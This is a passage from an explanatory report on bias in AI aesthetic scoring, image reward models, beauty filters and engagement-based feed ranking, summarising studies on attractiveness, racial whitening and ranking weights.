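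The second collection, WikiArt, holds 81,444 pictures of mainly modern Western art. Cityscapes, landscapes and portraits make up 39 percent of the collection but 73 percent of the pictures scoring 6.5 or more. Of the 214 works by Édouard Cortès, a French painter of city streets, 208 scored that high, compared with one of Picasso's 762 and none of Dalí's 479. None of the nearly 5,000 abstract paintings reached 6.5.

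Taylor and colleagues see an "imperial gaze" in the museum results, meaning that the predictor scores the world's art according to white Western taste. But part of the pattern may come from the kind of object and how it is photographed. Greek and Roman art had the lowest median score of any department, although Western taste has long valued it, and no armour or musical instrument reached 6.5 either. A photograph of a vase on a plain background may score badly regardless of who made it. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for flat, figurative work could account for some of the gap. Comparing works of the same kind, such as Persian and European manuscript paintings, would show how much of the gap remains. Whatever the cause, a developer who filters at 6.5 will lose the African and Islamic works.

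They also suggest that the predictor is closer to a measure of photorealism than of beauty, which fits the low scores for abstract art. But the high scorers may be better described as showing recognizable scenes and people, since Impressionist paintings scored about as well as Realist ones, and Hokusai's work, which also scored well, doesn't look photographic.

The researchers searched the captions of LAION's own web pictures for identity words and compared how often each word occurred among pictures scoring above 6.5 with how often it would occur there by chance. Words for women were the most over-represented and appeared in 15,706 captions. Words for men and for LGBTQ+ people were under-represented, and "transgender" occurred in nine captions. Pictures whose captions mentioned Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were more likely than chance to score above 6.5, and those whose captions mentioned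 Jews or Muslims were less likely.

Captions are an imperfect guide to what pictures contain. Taylor and colleagues point out that people seldom write "white" in a caption when the person shown is white, so the comparison of racial groups is unreliable. They connect the result for women with the "male gaze" that critics have described in Western painting. The captions fit that interpretation but don't show how the pictures portray the women. Krea, a company that makes image generators, examined the predictor and found a similar tilt. *The Rise of Opinionated Models* (2025), an essay on models with a declared taste, quotes Krea's finding that the scores are "highly biased" towards women, blurry backgrounds, soft textures and bright images.

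Taylor and colleagues also caution that the museum's departments reflect colonial categories, such as the single department that holds the arts of Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas. They add that they cannot tell from their documents why Schuhmann chose these three datasets, and that finding out would take interviews. The match between the raters and the results suggests that the raters' tastes shaped the scores, but nobody has retrained the predictor with different raters to see whether the scores change.

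### Attractive faces and better pictures

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, found that developers can only partly avoid these problems by recruiting ordinary people and asking them about quality instead of taste. They analysed the answers of 47 people recruited online, who each ranked 20 sets of four faces and then rated the attractiveness of every face from 0 to 100. The participants believed that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were photographs of real celebrities. The researchers asked some participants to rank the pictures by "image fidelity/quality" and others to rank them by aesthetic preference.

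The main test used only the two real photographs in each set, which should have been about equally good as pictures. Participants still tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, whether they were judging quality (p = 0.0018) or aesthetics (p = 0.0006). The tendency was stronger with the aesthetic wording (p = 0.028). These p-values make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't measure the size of the bias. Participants also rated attractiveness after ranking the pictures, which may have inflated the bias, because having just put a face first might lead someone to rate it as more attractive.

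Popular leaderboards rank image generators with Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess, based on which of two pictures people prefer. Mannering and colleagues used their participants' choices to simulate how much attractiveness could affect such ratings. When they compared less attractive real faces, rated 34.1 on average, with more attractive generated ones, rated 67.9, the generated faces finished about 124 Elo points ahead, which corresponds to winning roughly two comparisons in three. When the real faces were more attractive by about 10 points on the rating scale, they led by only 12 Elo points. The researchers chose these pairings to show what could happen, so the 124-point gap is not an estimate of the error in any actual leaderboard.

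They next examined five reward models trained on human preferences. Starting from 100 faces, they used software to alter one trait at a time, such as hair colour, age or attractiveness, and produced 16,000 pictures. Of the 40 traits, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score in four of the models: 0.68 in HPSv2.1, 0.64 in PickScore, 0.52 in HPSv3 and 0.49 in MPS, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The editing may have changed other things along with attractiveness, but HPSv3's scores also correlated with attractiveness, at 0.35, in two collections of unedited photographs.

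ImageReward, the fifth model, had a weaker correlation of 0.30. Its developers told raters to consider fidelity, harmlessness and how well the picture matched the text, so the result is consistent with the finding about wording. The raters also had to describe and score each picture before ranking it, and this extra attention may have mattered as much as the wording of the instructions.

The LAION predictor showed no clear link with attractiveness. Mannering and colleagues mistakenly treated it as a control that had not learned from human preferences, when it was trained on ratings of how much people liked pictures. Human ratings therefore do not always produce this bias, which may depend on whether people judge one picture at a time or choose between several.

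### How steering narrows the faces

Mannering and colleagues then used the scores to steer generators. When asked for "a photo of an unattractive face", the open generator PixArt-α produced pictures that averaged 0.15 on an automated attractiveness scale from 0 to 1. After 20 steps of steering by HPSv2.1, the average for the same request was 0.87. In a longer run with 300 faces, 61 changed from male to female and 3 from female to male, according to an automated classifier. Nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger. When the researchers retrained another generator with PickScore, its non-white faces often turned white.

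As a remedy, they corrected the scores after the reward model had produced them:

adjusted score = S + β₀A + β₁

S is the original score, A is the predicted attractiveness of the face, and β₀ and β₁ are constants that the researchers fitted for each combination of generator and reward model. They chose the constants to make this quantity as small as possible:

(S − adjusted score)² + λ × I(A; adjusted score)

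The first term keeps the new score close to the old one. I is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about the score from the face's attractiveness, and λ sets its weight. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 pictures, the correction reduced the correlation between HPSv3's score and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09.

The correction is only partial. It uses a second model to measure attractiveness, so it depends on the taste of the people who rated that model's training faces. Mannering and colleagues tested it on scores but did not train a generator with them. They consider the effect of the wording of the instructions the more durable result, because better instructions would reduce the bias in the ratings themselves.

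### Asking for an ugly picture

Reward models take the user's request into account, so they should score an ugly picture highly when the user wanted one. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Position*, a paper that opposes aligning generators with a single universal taste. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to ask for two to four features that rating guides treat as faults, such as poor lighting or missing detail. Image generators then produced one picture from each original caption and one from its rewritten version. Each reward model scored both pictures against the rewritten caption, and the researchers counted how often the picture that matched it scored higher.

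HPSv3 picked the picture that fitted the caption 38.1 percent of the time, HPSv2.1 56.5 percent, ImageReward 76.2 percent and PickScore 85.1 percent. Guessing would have been right half the time. CLIP and BLIP, two older models that only match pictures to text, were right 91.3 and 96.5 percent of the time. A language model had labelled which picture fitted the caption, but its labels agreed closely with those of human raters.

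Because CLIP and BLIP did so well without preference training, Guo and colleagues conclude that this training caused the failures. Their conclusion is persuasive for HPSv3 and HPSv2.1, but PickScore was also trained on preferences and came fairly close to CLIP, so preference training need not hurt performance this much.

Sad and angry faces also lost points. Guo and colleagues edited happy pictures to show negative emotions, then gave the reward models captions that specified those emotions. HPSv3 scored the angry face above the happy one in only 19 percent of cases, while BLIP did so in 96 percent. They also collected 2,928 photographs in which the photographer had used blur, grain or extreme exposure on purpose, and generated a clean picture of the same subject for each. Even when the caption specified the effect, HPSv3 gave the clean picture 5.90 points more on average, on a scale that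 runs roughly from 0 to 15 and on which Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23.

Almost 89 percent of HPSv3's raters were between 18 and 40 years old. Its developers selected for agreement. They required raters to agree with professional artists 80 percent of the time, and they trained only on pairs of pictures where confidence in the raters' shared choice exceeded 95 percent. This gives clean data but excludes the pictures that people disagree about, which are likely to include deliberately ugly art.

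The same preferences show up in generators such as DanceFlux, a version of FLUX that its developers tuned partly with HPSv2.1. In about 64 percent of cases, the picture DanceFlux generated when asked for an ugly image fitted that request no better than the picture it generated from the ordinary request.

### Faces when nobody mentions beauty

Most people who ask for a picture of a nurse do not say how attractive the nurse should be. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) gave 27 image generators requests that did not mention attractiveness, varying the occupation, sex, and racial or national group. They had 550 American adults rate a sample of the images alongside photographs of real people.

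The photographs averaged 3.10 on a scale from 1 to 7. All 23 generators with enough rated pictures scored higher, by 0.34 to 2.06 points. Part of the gap may reflect lighting and pose, since the photographs came from research collections rather than studio shoots, but a two-point difference is still very large on this scale. By automated measures, 37 percent of the faces generated from requests for women scored above the median professional fashion model.

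The automated measures suggested that newer releases were coming closer to ordinary photographs, but the human-rated gap for Midjourney grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points between versions 6 and 8, and OpenAI's fell only from 2.06 to 1.81. A company that relied only on automated scores could conclude that it was solving a problem that its users would say had hardly changed.

Alvero and colleagues used three automated measures to score the attractiveness of generated faces. White faces ranked highest on one measure and Korean faces on another, but Black, Ethiopian and Nigerian faces ranked lowest on all three. Because the measures might themselves be biased, the researchers also applied them to photographs. On their main measure, the generators widened the gap between white and Black faces from 0.23 standard deviations in the photographs to 0.61 in the generated pictures.

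Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, studied requests that do specify appearance. They used two open models to generate 5,984 pictures from requests that covered flattering, neutral and unflattering traits. Sixty women and non-binary social media users in Britain judged 1,200 of them. Overall, 86.5 percent of the pictures showed people with lighter skin, and 74 percent showed people who looked young. Requests for stereotypically ugly traits, such as a wide nose, produced more sexualized pictures than other requests did. A user who asks these models for a less conventional appearance may therefore get pictures they did not want either.

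Alvero and colleagues also tested whether such faces affect how people treat one another. In a simulated hiring task, 570 American adults assessed job candidates. Participants who saw some profiles with very attractive AI-generated faces later advanced 72.5 percent of a set of real candidates to interview, compared with 77.4 percent among participants who had seen only real faces. Lightly retouched photographs had no such effect. The researchers chose generated faces with an average attractiveness rating of 5.75 out of 7, so typical generated faces may not have the same effect.

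### Is a conventional default defensible?

A developer could answer that some default is unavoidable and that most people would presumably prefer a pleasant picture to an ugly one. Guo and colleagues partly agree, since they think a system may reasonably follow general taste as long as the user has not asked for anything else.

But a default should give way when someone asks for something else, and the steered version of PixArt-α produced attractive faces even when asked for unattractive ones. Majority taste is a poor justification for that, because people who want cheerful pictures lose nothing when someone else gets the gloomy one they requested. There may not be a technical justification either. In Guo and colleagues' tests, Google's Nano Banana changed its pictures more than any other generator when asked for ugliness, and it also does well on conventional requests.

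The evidence that most users want conventional beauty is also weaker than it looks. Raters usually compare pictures they have no use for. Someone illustrating a leaflet about eczema, or a novel set in a care home, may find a page of gorgeous young people useless. Mannering and colleagues found that the preference also depends on how the question is worded. The raters may also differ a good deal from the users. Researchers would learn more by giving people a task and asking which picture they would use for it.

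Even a well-measured majority preference for attractive faces would not explain why the generators beautify white faces more than Black ones. If the raters' preferences cause that gap, the developer has to decide whether to reproduce them.

Removing unusual pictures from the training data does not reliably improve an image generator's output. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes an extra filter for brightness, shape and naturalness that made the results worse. The generator's score for drawing legible text fell from 0.52 to 0.12, and the developers dropped the filter. This did not test a beauty score, but it shows that filtering by a plausible idea of a "good" picture can unintentionally remove some of a generator's abilities.

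Some developers no longer try to match general taste and offer their own instead. Black Forest Labs calls its *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* an "opinionated" model with a distinctive look. *The Rise of Opinionated Models* argues that averaging many tastes produces images nobody much likes. In Guo and colleagues' tests, this model followed requests for ugly images better than the other FLUX models did. A small team's taste is no more representative than Schuhmann's was, but users who know whose taste a model reflects can choose another one.

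Taylor and colleagues would prefer developers to stop scoring beauty and instead measure describable qualities, such as photorealism or motion blur. An artist could then look for a model strong in a particular style. The researchers doubt that companies will want this, because it is harder to advertise a model as "better for some purposes" than as "best".

### What developers disclose

Mannering and colleagues checked the documentation of the 18 open-weight generators, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on a leading public leaderboard in August 2026. Ten had been trained on human preferences, three had not, and the documentation for the other five was inconclusive. The count excludes closed systems such as Midjourney. Developers who release a model's parameters may still say little about its training data. Stability AI, for example, describes the data for Stable Diffusion 3.5 only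 in general terms, as a wide variety that includes "filtered publicly available data".

Several recent reports mention a beauty score without identifying the people behind it. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) describes using one to suppress pictures with "poor visual appeal" while trying to keep a range of styles. Krea describes preference optimization for its Krea 2 models, aimed at spanning many aesthetics. *WeLM-Image* (2026) is somewhat more open, describing an internal model inspired by pairwise preferences and publishing the distribution of scores and sample pictures from four score ranges, so readers can at least see what the model scores highly.

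Other teams name the predictor they use, which lets outsiders test it as Taylor and colleagues did. Four years after the LAION predictor's release, *BlendFusion* (2026) still included it as an optional filter for training data. *Fine-T2I* (2026) built its dataset with a newer one, Aesthetic Predictor V2.5, and kept only pictures that scored above 5.5.

Some developers now use a general-purpose AI model to judge pictures. For *Intern Lumina U2* (2026), a model from the Qwen family scored each picture's composition, colour, lighting and artistic expression from 0 to 100, and the developers kept the top 70 percent, a cut-off of about 74. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) prints the full instructions for a similar judge. They list over-saturation and unnatural skin texture as defects, reserve a 10 for "gallery quality" and set the pass mark at 6. Readers can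 therefore object to the criteria, but the judge's standard for gallery quality comes from its training, which is harder to trace to particular people than LAION's ratings are.

*JoyAI-Image* (2026) describes its human raters' instructions in unusual detail. The raters scored pictures for the final stages of training, with aesthetics counting for 50 percent of the score, information density for 30 and purity of style for 20. Supervisors expected 30 to 40 percent of pictures to receive a zero and watched for inflated scores. They also found that raters undervalued traditional forms such as Chinese ink painting and overrated dark, artistic photographs. The developers treated both as calibration errors and retrained the raters with examples from photography competitions, films and high-end commercial photography.

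## Beauty filters: a target face built into software

A beauty filter changes a real face, usually live on the owner's phone, rather than inventing one as an image generator does. Snapchat introduced face filters in 2015, and other platforms soon copied them. Many are jokes, such as dog ears, but beauty filters typically smooth the skin, enlarge the eyes, narrow the nose and fill out the lips. Somebody has to decide in advance how large the eyes should be and how narrow the nose.

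### How a filter changes a face

Older filters apply fixed geometric changes to the face. A detection model finds landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and the edges of the nostrils. Google's MediaPipe Face Mesh, a widely used tool, tracks 468 of these points. The filter joins them into a mesh of triangles, moves some of the points and stretches the picture to fit. It then evens out the skin colour and paints make-up in positions tied to the landmarks. The filter repeats these steps for every frame of video.

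One way for a designer to control the movement is to set a target. For the width of a nose, the rule might be:

new width = (1 − s) × old width + s × target width

Here s is the strength of the filter, from 0 (no change) to 1 (everyone gets the target). Suppose the target is 30 mm and s is 0.5. A nose 40 mm wide shrinks to 35 mm, and one 32 mm wide shrinks to 31 mm, so the difference between them falls from 8 mm to 4 mm. A filter can also work without a target, for example by narrowing every nose by a tenth. That preserves more of the difference between people, but the designer has still decided that noses ought to be narrower.

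*Data-Driven Enhancement of Facial Attractiveness* (Leyvand, Cohen-Or and colleagues, 2008) describes a program that uses people's ratings of faces instead of a designer's numbers. The researchers measured the distances between features on the rated faces and trained a model to predict the ratings from those distances. Given a new face, the program searched for a similar set of distances with a higher predicted rating and reshaped the face to match. Each face gets its own target, but the raters' taste determines which changes count as improvements.

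Newer filters learn the whole transformation from examples. In a generative adversarial network, one neural network alters faces while a second learns to distinguish the altered faces from pictures with the desired look. The first is trained to produce faces that the second mistakes for those pictures, usually with a penalty for making the person unrecognizable. Nobody has to specify the width of a nose, so whoever chose the example pictures set the standard, perhaps without noticing that most of the people in them had narrow noses.

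Bold Glamour, which TikTok released in 2023, probably belongs to this newer type. TikTok has not disclosed the method, but experts suspect an adversarial network, according to *Researchers have decoded TikTok's viral Bold Glamour filter* (Petrova, 2025). The effect holds when users move or put a hand in front of their face, so viewers may not realize that a filter is on. Doh reports in *Faces in the Machine*, a doctoral thesis on face-analysis software, that about 250 million videos have featured the filter.

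### Do filtered faces become more alike?

Filters are hard to study because companies keep the code secret and most filters work only on a live camera. For *OpenFilter*, Riccio, Psomas and colleagues (2022) ran Instagram on a simulated Android phone and fed it stored photographs as if they came from the camera. An automatic clicker applied a filter and saved the result. The setup could process about 22,000 pictures a day. The researchers used it to apply eight popular beauty filters to FairFace, a collection of 108,501 photographs of people from seven racial groups, and published the filtered version as FairBeauty.

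To test whether the filters made people look more alike, the researchers used six face-recognition models, which turn faces into embeddings much as CLIP does with pictures. For each model, they measured the distance between the two embeddings in each of 500 pairs of faces. With all six models, the average distance was smaller after filtering.

Some of this similarity may come from lost detail, such as smoothed skin, rather than from movement towards a common face shape. The researchers also blurred and pixelated the original photographs, and depending on the model, the filters shrank the distances between faces about as much as one or the other of these treatments did. The filtered faces were still distinguishable. On a separate set of photographs with a mixture of filters, three recognition models correctly judged whether two pictures showed the same person more than 99 percent of the time.

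### Lighter skin and different features

Riccio and Oliver (2022), in *Racial Bias in the Beautyverse*, then tested whether the filters make faces look whiter. They used two programs that predict a person's race to compare original and filtered versions of 5,000 FairFace photographs from each racial group. The average score for "White" rose for every group in both programs, but the size of the rise varied widely. In one program, the average "White" score for Middle Eastern faces rose from 27.7 to 35.4 out of 100, while in the other, the score for Southeast Asian faces rose only from 27.0 to 27.7. The pictures were small, which hides some of a filter's effects, and one of the programs misclassified many people as white even before filtering.

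The same laboratory followed this up with 3,164 clearer, front-facing photographs. One program labelled 8.2 percent of the Latino faces as white before filtering and 34.1 percent afterwards. Blurring the originals raised the figure to 14.4 percent at most, so lost detail explains only a small part of the change. Filtering raised the figure from 16 to 35 percent for Middle Eastern faces, but only from 0.4 to 1.2 percent for Black faces. The filters evidently had the most effect on faces that the software already tended to mistake for white ones.

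The follow-up also examined which parts of each picture most influenced the guess. When a face's label switched to white, those parts had usually brightened more than in faces whose label stayed correct. The difference was statistically reliable in only one of the two programs. It was also smaller for Latino and Middle Eastern faces, whose labels switched most often, which suggests that the reshaped eyes, noses and mouths influenced the guess as well as the skin colour.

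Race classifiers are crude because they learn from labels that people have put on photographs. A higher "White" score means that a filtered face looks more like the faces with that label, but it doesn't show what the filter's maker intended. Pale skin was a mark of status in parts of Asia long before European rule, so a designer who follows a local ideal could produce the same score as one who follows a European ideal. For a Latino user who comes out paler, the effect on the photograph is much the same whichever ideal the designer followed.

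### Bold Glamour's two faces

TikTok says its Bold Glamour filter adapts to the user's own face. Doh, Canali and Oliver (2025), in *What TikTok Claims, what Bold Glamour Does*, tested the filter on 208 photographs from the Chicago Face Database, a research collection in which people state their own race and gender. They chose 26 men and 26 women from each of four groups: Asian, Black, Latino and white. They turned the photographs into one-minute videos, played the videos in front of a phone on a ring light, and recorded every face with and without the filter. They then used software to line up each pair of frames and map the changes across 30 regions of the face.

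The filter has separate versions for men and women. *Filters of Identity* (Doh, Canali and Oliver, 2025) explains that it selects one automatically and that the user can't correct a wrong selection. *TikTok's Confidence-Destroying Bold Glamour Filter is the Logical Product of Platforms* (Tech Policy Press, 2023) notes that the filter puts no make-up on faces it classifies as masculine. A man who wants the lipstick therefore can't choose it, and a non-binary user has to accept one version or the other.

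The software's gender guesses were wrong more often for some racial groups, and Black women had the highest error rate. A woman whom the software takes for a man gets the men's version of the filter. With only 26 people in each group, one mistake changes a group's error rate by almost four percentage points, so the ranking of the groups is less certain than the finding that mistakes happen. But *When Algorithms Play Favorites* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a related experiment. Gender classifiers made more errors on less attractive synthetic faces, especially those of non-white women. A filter that relies on such a classifier may work worst for the people whose faces are furthest from its target.

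Doh and colleagues also found that Bold Glamour moves faces towards what they call Western standards, with lighter skin, smaller noses, larger eyes and fuller lips. Fuller lips are not a typical European feature, so the target may be closer to a look now fashionable among influencers, which borrows from several groups, than to an average white face. The photographs all had plain backgrounds and neutral expressions, so the filter might behave somewhat differently on a real selfie.

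TikTok's rules for Effect House, its tool for outside filter makers, prohibit filters that promote unattainable beauty ideals. Doh and colleagues argue that the company breaks this principle by developing and promoting filters such as Bold Glamour. Their criticism depends on the meaning of "unattainable". Petrova describes a study in a plastic surgery journal which found that Bold Glamour's changes often match the aims of common cosmetic procedures, so some of them are attainable in a clinic. The rule would be easier to apply if it named specific changes, such as altering bone structure or lightening skin.

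### Who sets the target

Independent creators made the eight Instagram filters in FairBeauty. One creator made three of them, and three of the filters have "baby" in their names. Riccio and colleagues picked the filters for their popularity without considering where the creators came from. Their audits therefore measure which faces the filters fit but do not identify whose taste the filters reflect.

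Creators share control with the platforms, which supply the design tools and decide which filters to promote or remove. nss G-Club, an online magazine, reported that in March 2025 CapCut, a video editor owned by TikTok's parent company, withdrew a "chubby filter" that made people look fatter, after it had become widely used and drawn criticism. Users also have some influence, because popular filters invite imitations, but they can choose only from what creators and platforms offer.

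In January 2025, Meta removed all third-party effects from Facebook, Instagram and Messenger and closed Meta Spark, the tool for making them. Doh connects the decision with criticism and legal action, while Meta attributed it to a change in product priorities. The removed effects included dog ears as well as plumped lips, and Meta kept its own effects, so Doh overstates the change when at one point calling it a ban on beauty filters. Thousands of outside creators used to contribute effects to Instagram, but Meta's own staff now decide which ones it offers.

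TikTok instead restricted filters by age. In November 2024 it announced that users under 18 would lose access to some effects that alter appearance, such as those that enlarge the eyes or plump the lips, but would keep effects such as animal ears. A 15-year-old who gave a false date of birth may still get the adult selection. The restriction also doesn't change the target faces built into the filters, which become available to users when they turn 18.

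By 2026 people can also retouch a selfie without a filter, by asking a general image editor such as Google's Nano Banana to do it. Neither Meta's closure nor TikTok's age limit covers these tools. Someone who asks one to "make me look better" gets a face shaped by the model's defaults, which have the same problems as the generated faces described earlier.

### What a filter does to first impressions

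Psychologists call people's tendency to credit good-looking strangers with unrelated virtues the "attractiveness halo". In *What is beautiful is still good*, Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) studied it with a beauty filter, because a filter can make the same person more attractive while changing little else. They ran photographs of 462 people of different ages and ethnic groups through a selfie app with more than 500 million downloads. Then 2,748 online participants each rated ten faces from 1 to 7 for attractiveness, intelligence, trustworthiness, sociability and happiness. Participants weren't told that half of their ten faces were filtered, and none saw the same person twice.

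The filter raised the typical attractiveness rating for 96.1 percent of the people and lowered it for none. The average rose from 3.57 to 5.01, and people with low initial ratings gained the most. Women gained slightly more than men (1.53 points against 1.34), and middle-aged people gained more than the young (1.57 against 1.18), though the young were still rated the most attractive. Ratings did not differ significantly by ethnic group before or after filtering.

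Filtered faces also scored higher on the four other traits. The researchers then measured how strongly those ratings depended on attractiveness:

| Trait | Rise in rating per extra point of attractiveness, original faces | The same, filtered faces | Variation explained by attractiveness, original faces | The same, filtered faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.30 | 0.12 | 33% | 4% |
| Trustworthiness | 0.20 | 0.17 | 18% | 7% |
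| Sociability | 0.39 | 0.38 | 36% | 32% |
| Happiness | 0.39 | 0.35 | 26% | 19% |

Among the original photographs, a face rated one point more attractive was rated 0.30 points more intelligent on average, compared with only 0.12 points among the filtered ones. Gulati and colleagues attribute the smaller difference mainly to saturation, meaning that beyond a certain level of attractiveness, looking even better does little to make a person seem more intelligent. They suggest that filters could reduce the bias in settings where looks shouldn't count.

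That would require everyone to use a filter. If only one job applicant sends a filtered photograph, the halo effect favours that applicant. Even with a filter on every picture, the benefit was small for sociability and happiness. People who don't use filters may lose out, much as real candidates did in Alvero and colleagues' hiring task after participants saw very attractive generated faces.

Participants rated women as more attractive but less intelligent than men, and both gaps were wider among the filtered faces. Gulati and colleagues also write that men saw women as less intelligent after filtering than before. Their evidence for this is weaker, because they rescaled the original and filtered ratings separately for that analysis and themselves warn against comparing the two sets directly. The safer conclusion is that women gained less than men did in perceived intelligence.

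All of the participants were native English speakers, most were white, and 94 percent lived in Britain, the United States or Canada. The study is therefore good evidence that the app's target fits English-speaking viewers. Testing whether the fit is as close in Lagos or Jakarta would require raters from those cities.

### Do users choose their filters freely?

Beauty filters can be defended as voluntary, and many people clearly want to use them. In Rosalind Gill's 2021 survey of 175 British women aged 18 to 30, which Doh describes, about 90 percent had used beauty filters and 48 percent used them at least once a week. But 94 percent also felt pressure to look a certain way on social media. The survey can't establish that the pressure caused the filtering, but it is a reason not to take heavy use as proof that people are happy with the standard. Leaked documents add to that reason, since they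 show that TikTok once told moderators to keep people with "ugly facial features" out of its recommended feed.

To choose freely, people also need some idea of what they are choosing. Doh sampled 150 users of each of ten popular TikTok filters. For seven of the ten, at least 94 percent of the sampled users were women, judging by the pronouns in their profiles, a method that can't classify people who list none. The filters' names included "Prettiest", "Cutie" and "Pure eyes", from which a user can't tell whether her nose will shrink. Filters usually bundle several changes, so a user who picks one for its eyelashes may also get lighter skin. Her choice is then poor evidence that she prefers lighter skin.

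Doh developed a "Disclaimer Block" that compares the face before and after filtering, colours in the areas that changed and lists the regions that changed most. A user could quickly see that a filter called "Bronze Make up" had also altered the mouth. Disclosure alone would not help someone who dislikes a change but can't switch it off, so Doh and colleagues also propose separate strength controls, presets based on several ideas of beauty, and an end to automatic gender guesses. Photo editors already have sliders, so the proposal is not technically ambitious, although phones have less computing power to spare during live video.

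With these controls, the argument that users choose freely would be fairly strong for adults. It is weak for Bold Glamour because the software determines the version and the user can only accept or reject it.

### Do people agree about attractive faces?

Another defence is that people everywhere like much the same faces, so a common target imposes very little on anyone. The usual evidence looks impressive. Langlois, Kalakanis and colleagues (2000), in *Maxims or Myths of Beauty?*, pooled earlier studies and put agreement between cultures at 0.94, where 1 would be perfect. But that figure describes the reliability of averages over groups of raters, which grows with the size of the group:

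reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the correlation between two individual raters and k is the number of raters. If raters agree only modestly, with r = 0.3, the average of 25 of them has a reliability of 0.91. Averaging largely cancels out individual tastes, so the averages of different groups can agree almost perfectly even when the people in them disagree a great deal.

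Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More: Is Beauty in the Eye of the Beholder?*, measured disagreement about facial attractiveness by having people rate the same faces more than once. Preferences that raters had in common counted as shared taste, preferences that one rater repeated but others didn't share counted as private taste, and whatever failed to repeat counted as noise. Across three experiments, private taste influenced ratings about as much as shared taste. A filter aimed at the average rater therefore captures shared taste but misses about half of what makes a face attractive to a particular person.

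Individual tastes in faces seem to come mostly from experience. In *Individual Aesthetic Preferences for Faces Are Shaped Mostly by Environments, Not Genes* (2015), Germine, Russell and colleagues had 547 pairs of identical twins and 214 pairs of fraternal twins rate 200 faces. Most of the variation in individual preferences came from experiences that twins in the same family did not share. The twins should have agreed more if upbringing in a common culture fixed people's taste in faces.

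Some apparently universal preferences also turn out to be local. In *Human Preferences for Sexually Dimorphic Faces May Be Evolutionarily Novel*, Scott, Clark and colleagues (2014) tested 12 populations that differed widely in economic development. Only people in highly developed societies preferred exaggeratedly feminine faces in women and exaggeratedly masculine faces in men. This finding is relevant to filters that have one version for each sex.

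Gulati and colleagues cite a study across 45 countries in which people credited attractive faces with most of the desirable traits tested, although other studies have found cultural differences. The 45-country result concerns what people infer from a face they find attractive, so people in two countries could make the same inference about quite different faces.

People probably share a preference for clear skin, symmetry and a roughly average face shape. That gives a filter maker some justification for hiding a spot, but narrowing noses is harder to defend this way because the average nose differs between populations. What looks average also depends on the faces people have been seeing. *Face adaptation to artificial filter characteristics* reports that earlier experiments generally found that exposure to altered faces has large effects on how people perceive other faces. Popular filters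 may therefore help to create the agreement that their makers could later cite.

Raters in these studies judged strangers, and nobody asked the people in the photographs how they wanted to look. A woman with her grandmother's nose may know that most raters would prefer a smaller one and still want to keep her own in her pictures.

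## Content ranking: treating behaviour as preference

Companies that train beauty scores ask people what they think of a picture, while social media companies mostly watch what people do. They record engagement, meaning behaviour such as clicks, replies and viewing time, and treat it as evidence of what each user wants to see. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour revealed preferences, as opposed to the stated preferences people give when asked.

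Some automatic selection is hard to avoid. People on X, formerly Twitter, write about 400 million posts a day in total, but each person reads only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025).

### How a feed is ranked

The software begins by gathering candidates, which are posts that it might show a particular user. Some come from accounts the user follows and others from the rest of the platform. For each candidate, a model then predicts the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, share it, hide it and so on. It learns to do this from records of what users did with earlier posts. Finally, the software combines the predictions into a score:

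score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight the company gives that action. Unwelcome actions, such as blocking the author, have negative weights. The posts with the highest scores appear at the top of the feed.

Suppose two posts compete for the top place in one user's feed, a photograph of a neighbour's new flower bed and a complaint about somebody's lawn. A like has a weight of 0.5.

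| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply weighs 5 | Score if a reply weighs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower bed | 20% | 1% | 0.150 | 0.120 |
| Complaint | 5% | 3% | 0.175 | 0.085 |

For the same user, posts and predictions, the complaint comes first when the reply weight is 5, and the flower bed comes first when it is 2. At a weight of 5, the company is willing to give up ten percentage points in the chance of a like for one more point in the chance of a reply. Its staff have decided that conversation matters that much more than approval, and the formula treats friendly and furious replies the same.

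A feed's objective therefore comes from both its users and the company's staff. The predictions are based on users' behaviour, and staff decide how much weight to give each kind of behaviour.

### Five likes for an angry face

Facebook's emoji reactions are an old but unusually clear example. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in *Five points for anger, one for a "like"*, a Washington Post article based on internal documents, that in 2017 Facebook began counting each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. The company reasoned that posts with many reactions kept people on the site.

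In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic content and low-quality news. Facebook lowered the weight of the angry reaction in stages and set it to zero in September 2020, when it also made "love" and "sad" reactions worth two likes each. Its researchers found that users then got less misinformation and graphic violence, while their level of activity didn't change.

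A Facebook user who clicks the angry face may be glad to have learned about an outrage, or may never want to see anything like it again. For three years, Facebook's formula counted the click as a request for more in both cases. The company could not tell the two apart from the number of clicks, so it could correct this only by deciding what the click meant.

### The weights X has published

X, formerly Twitter, has published more about its current ranking than most large platforms. It released part of its code in 2023. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's CSMaP research centre, noted that key parameters were missing. However, in an accompanying file, a like counted half as much as a retweet, and a reply that the post's author answered counted as much as 75 retweets. The company soon changed the file. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter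 showed us its algorithm* warns that platforms adjust such weights frequently, so any published table goes out of date unless the company maintains it.

X first released the code for its present system in January 2026, when its owner, Elon Musk, promised an update every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). X added the working weights on 13 August, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like").

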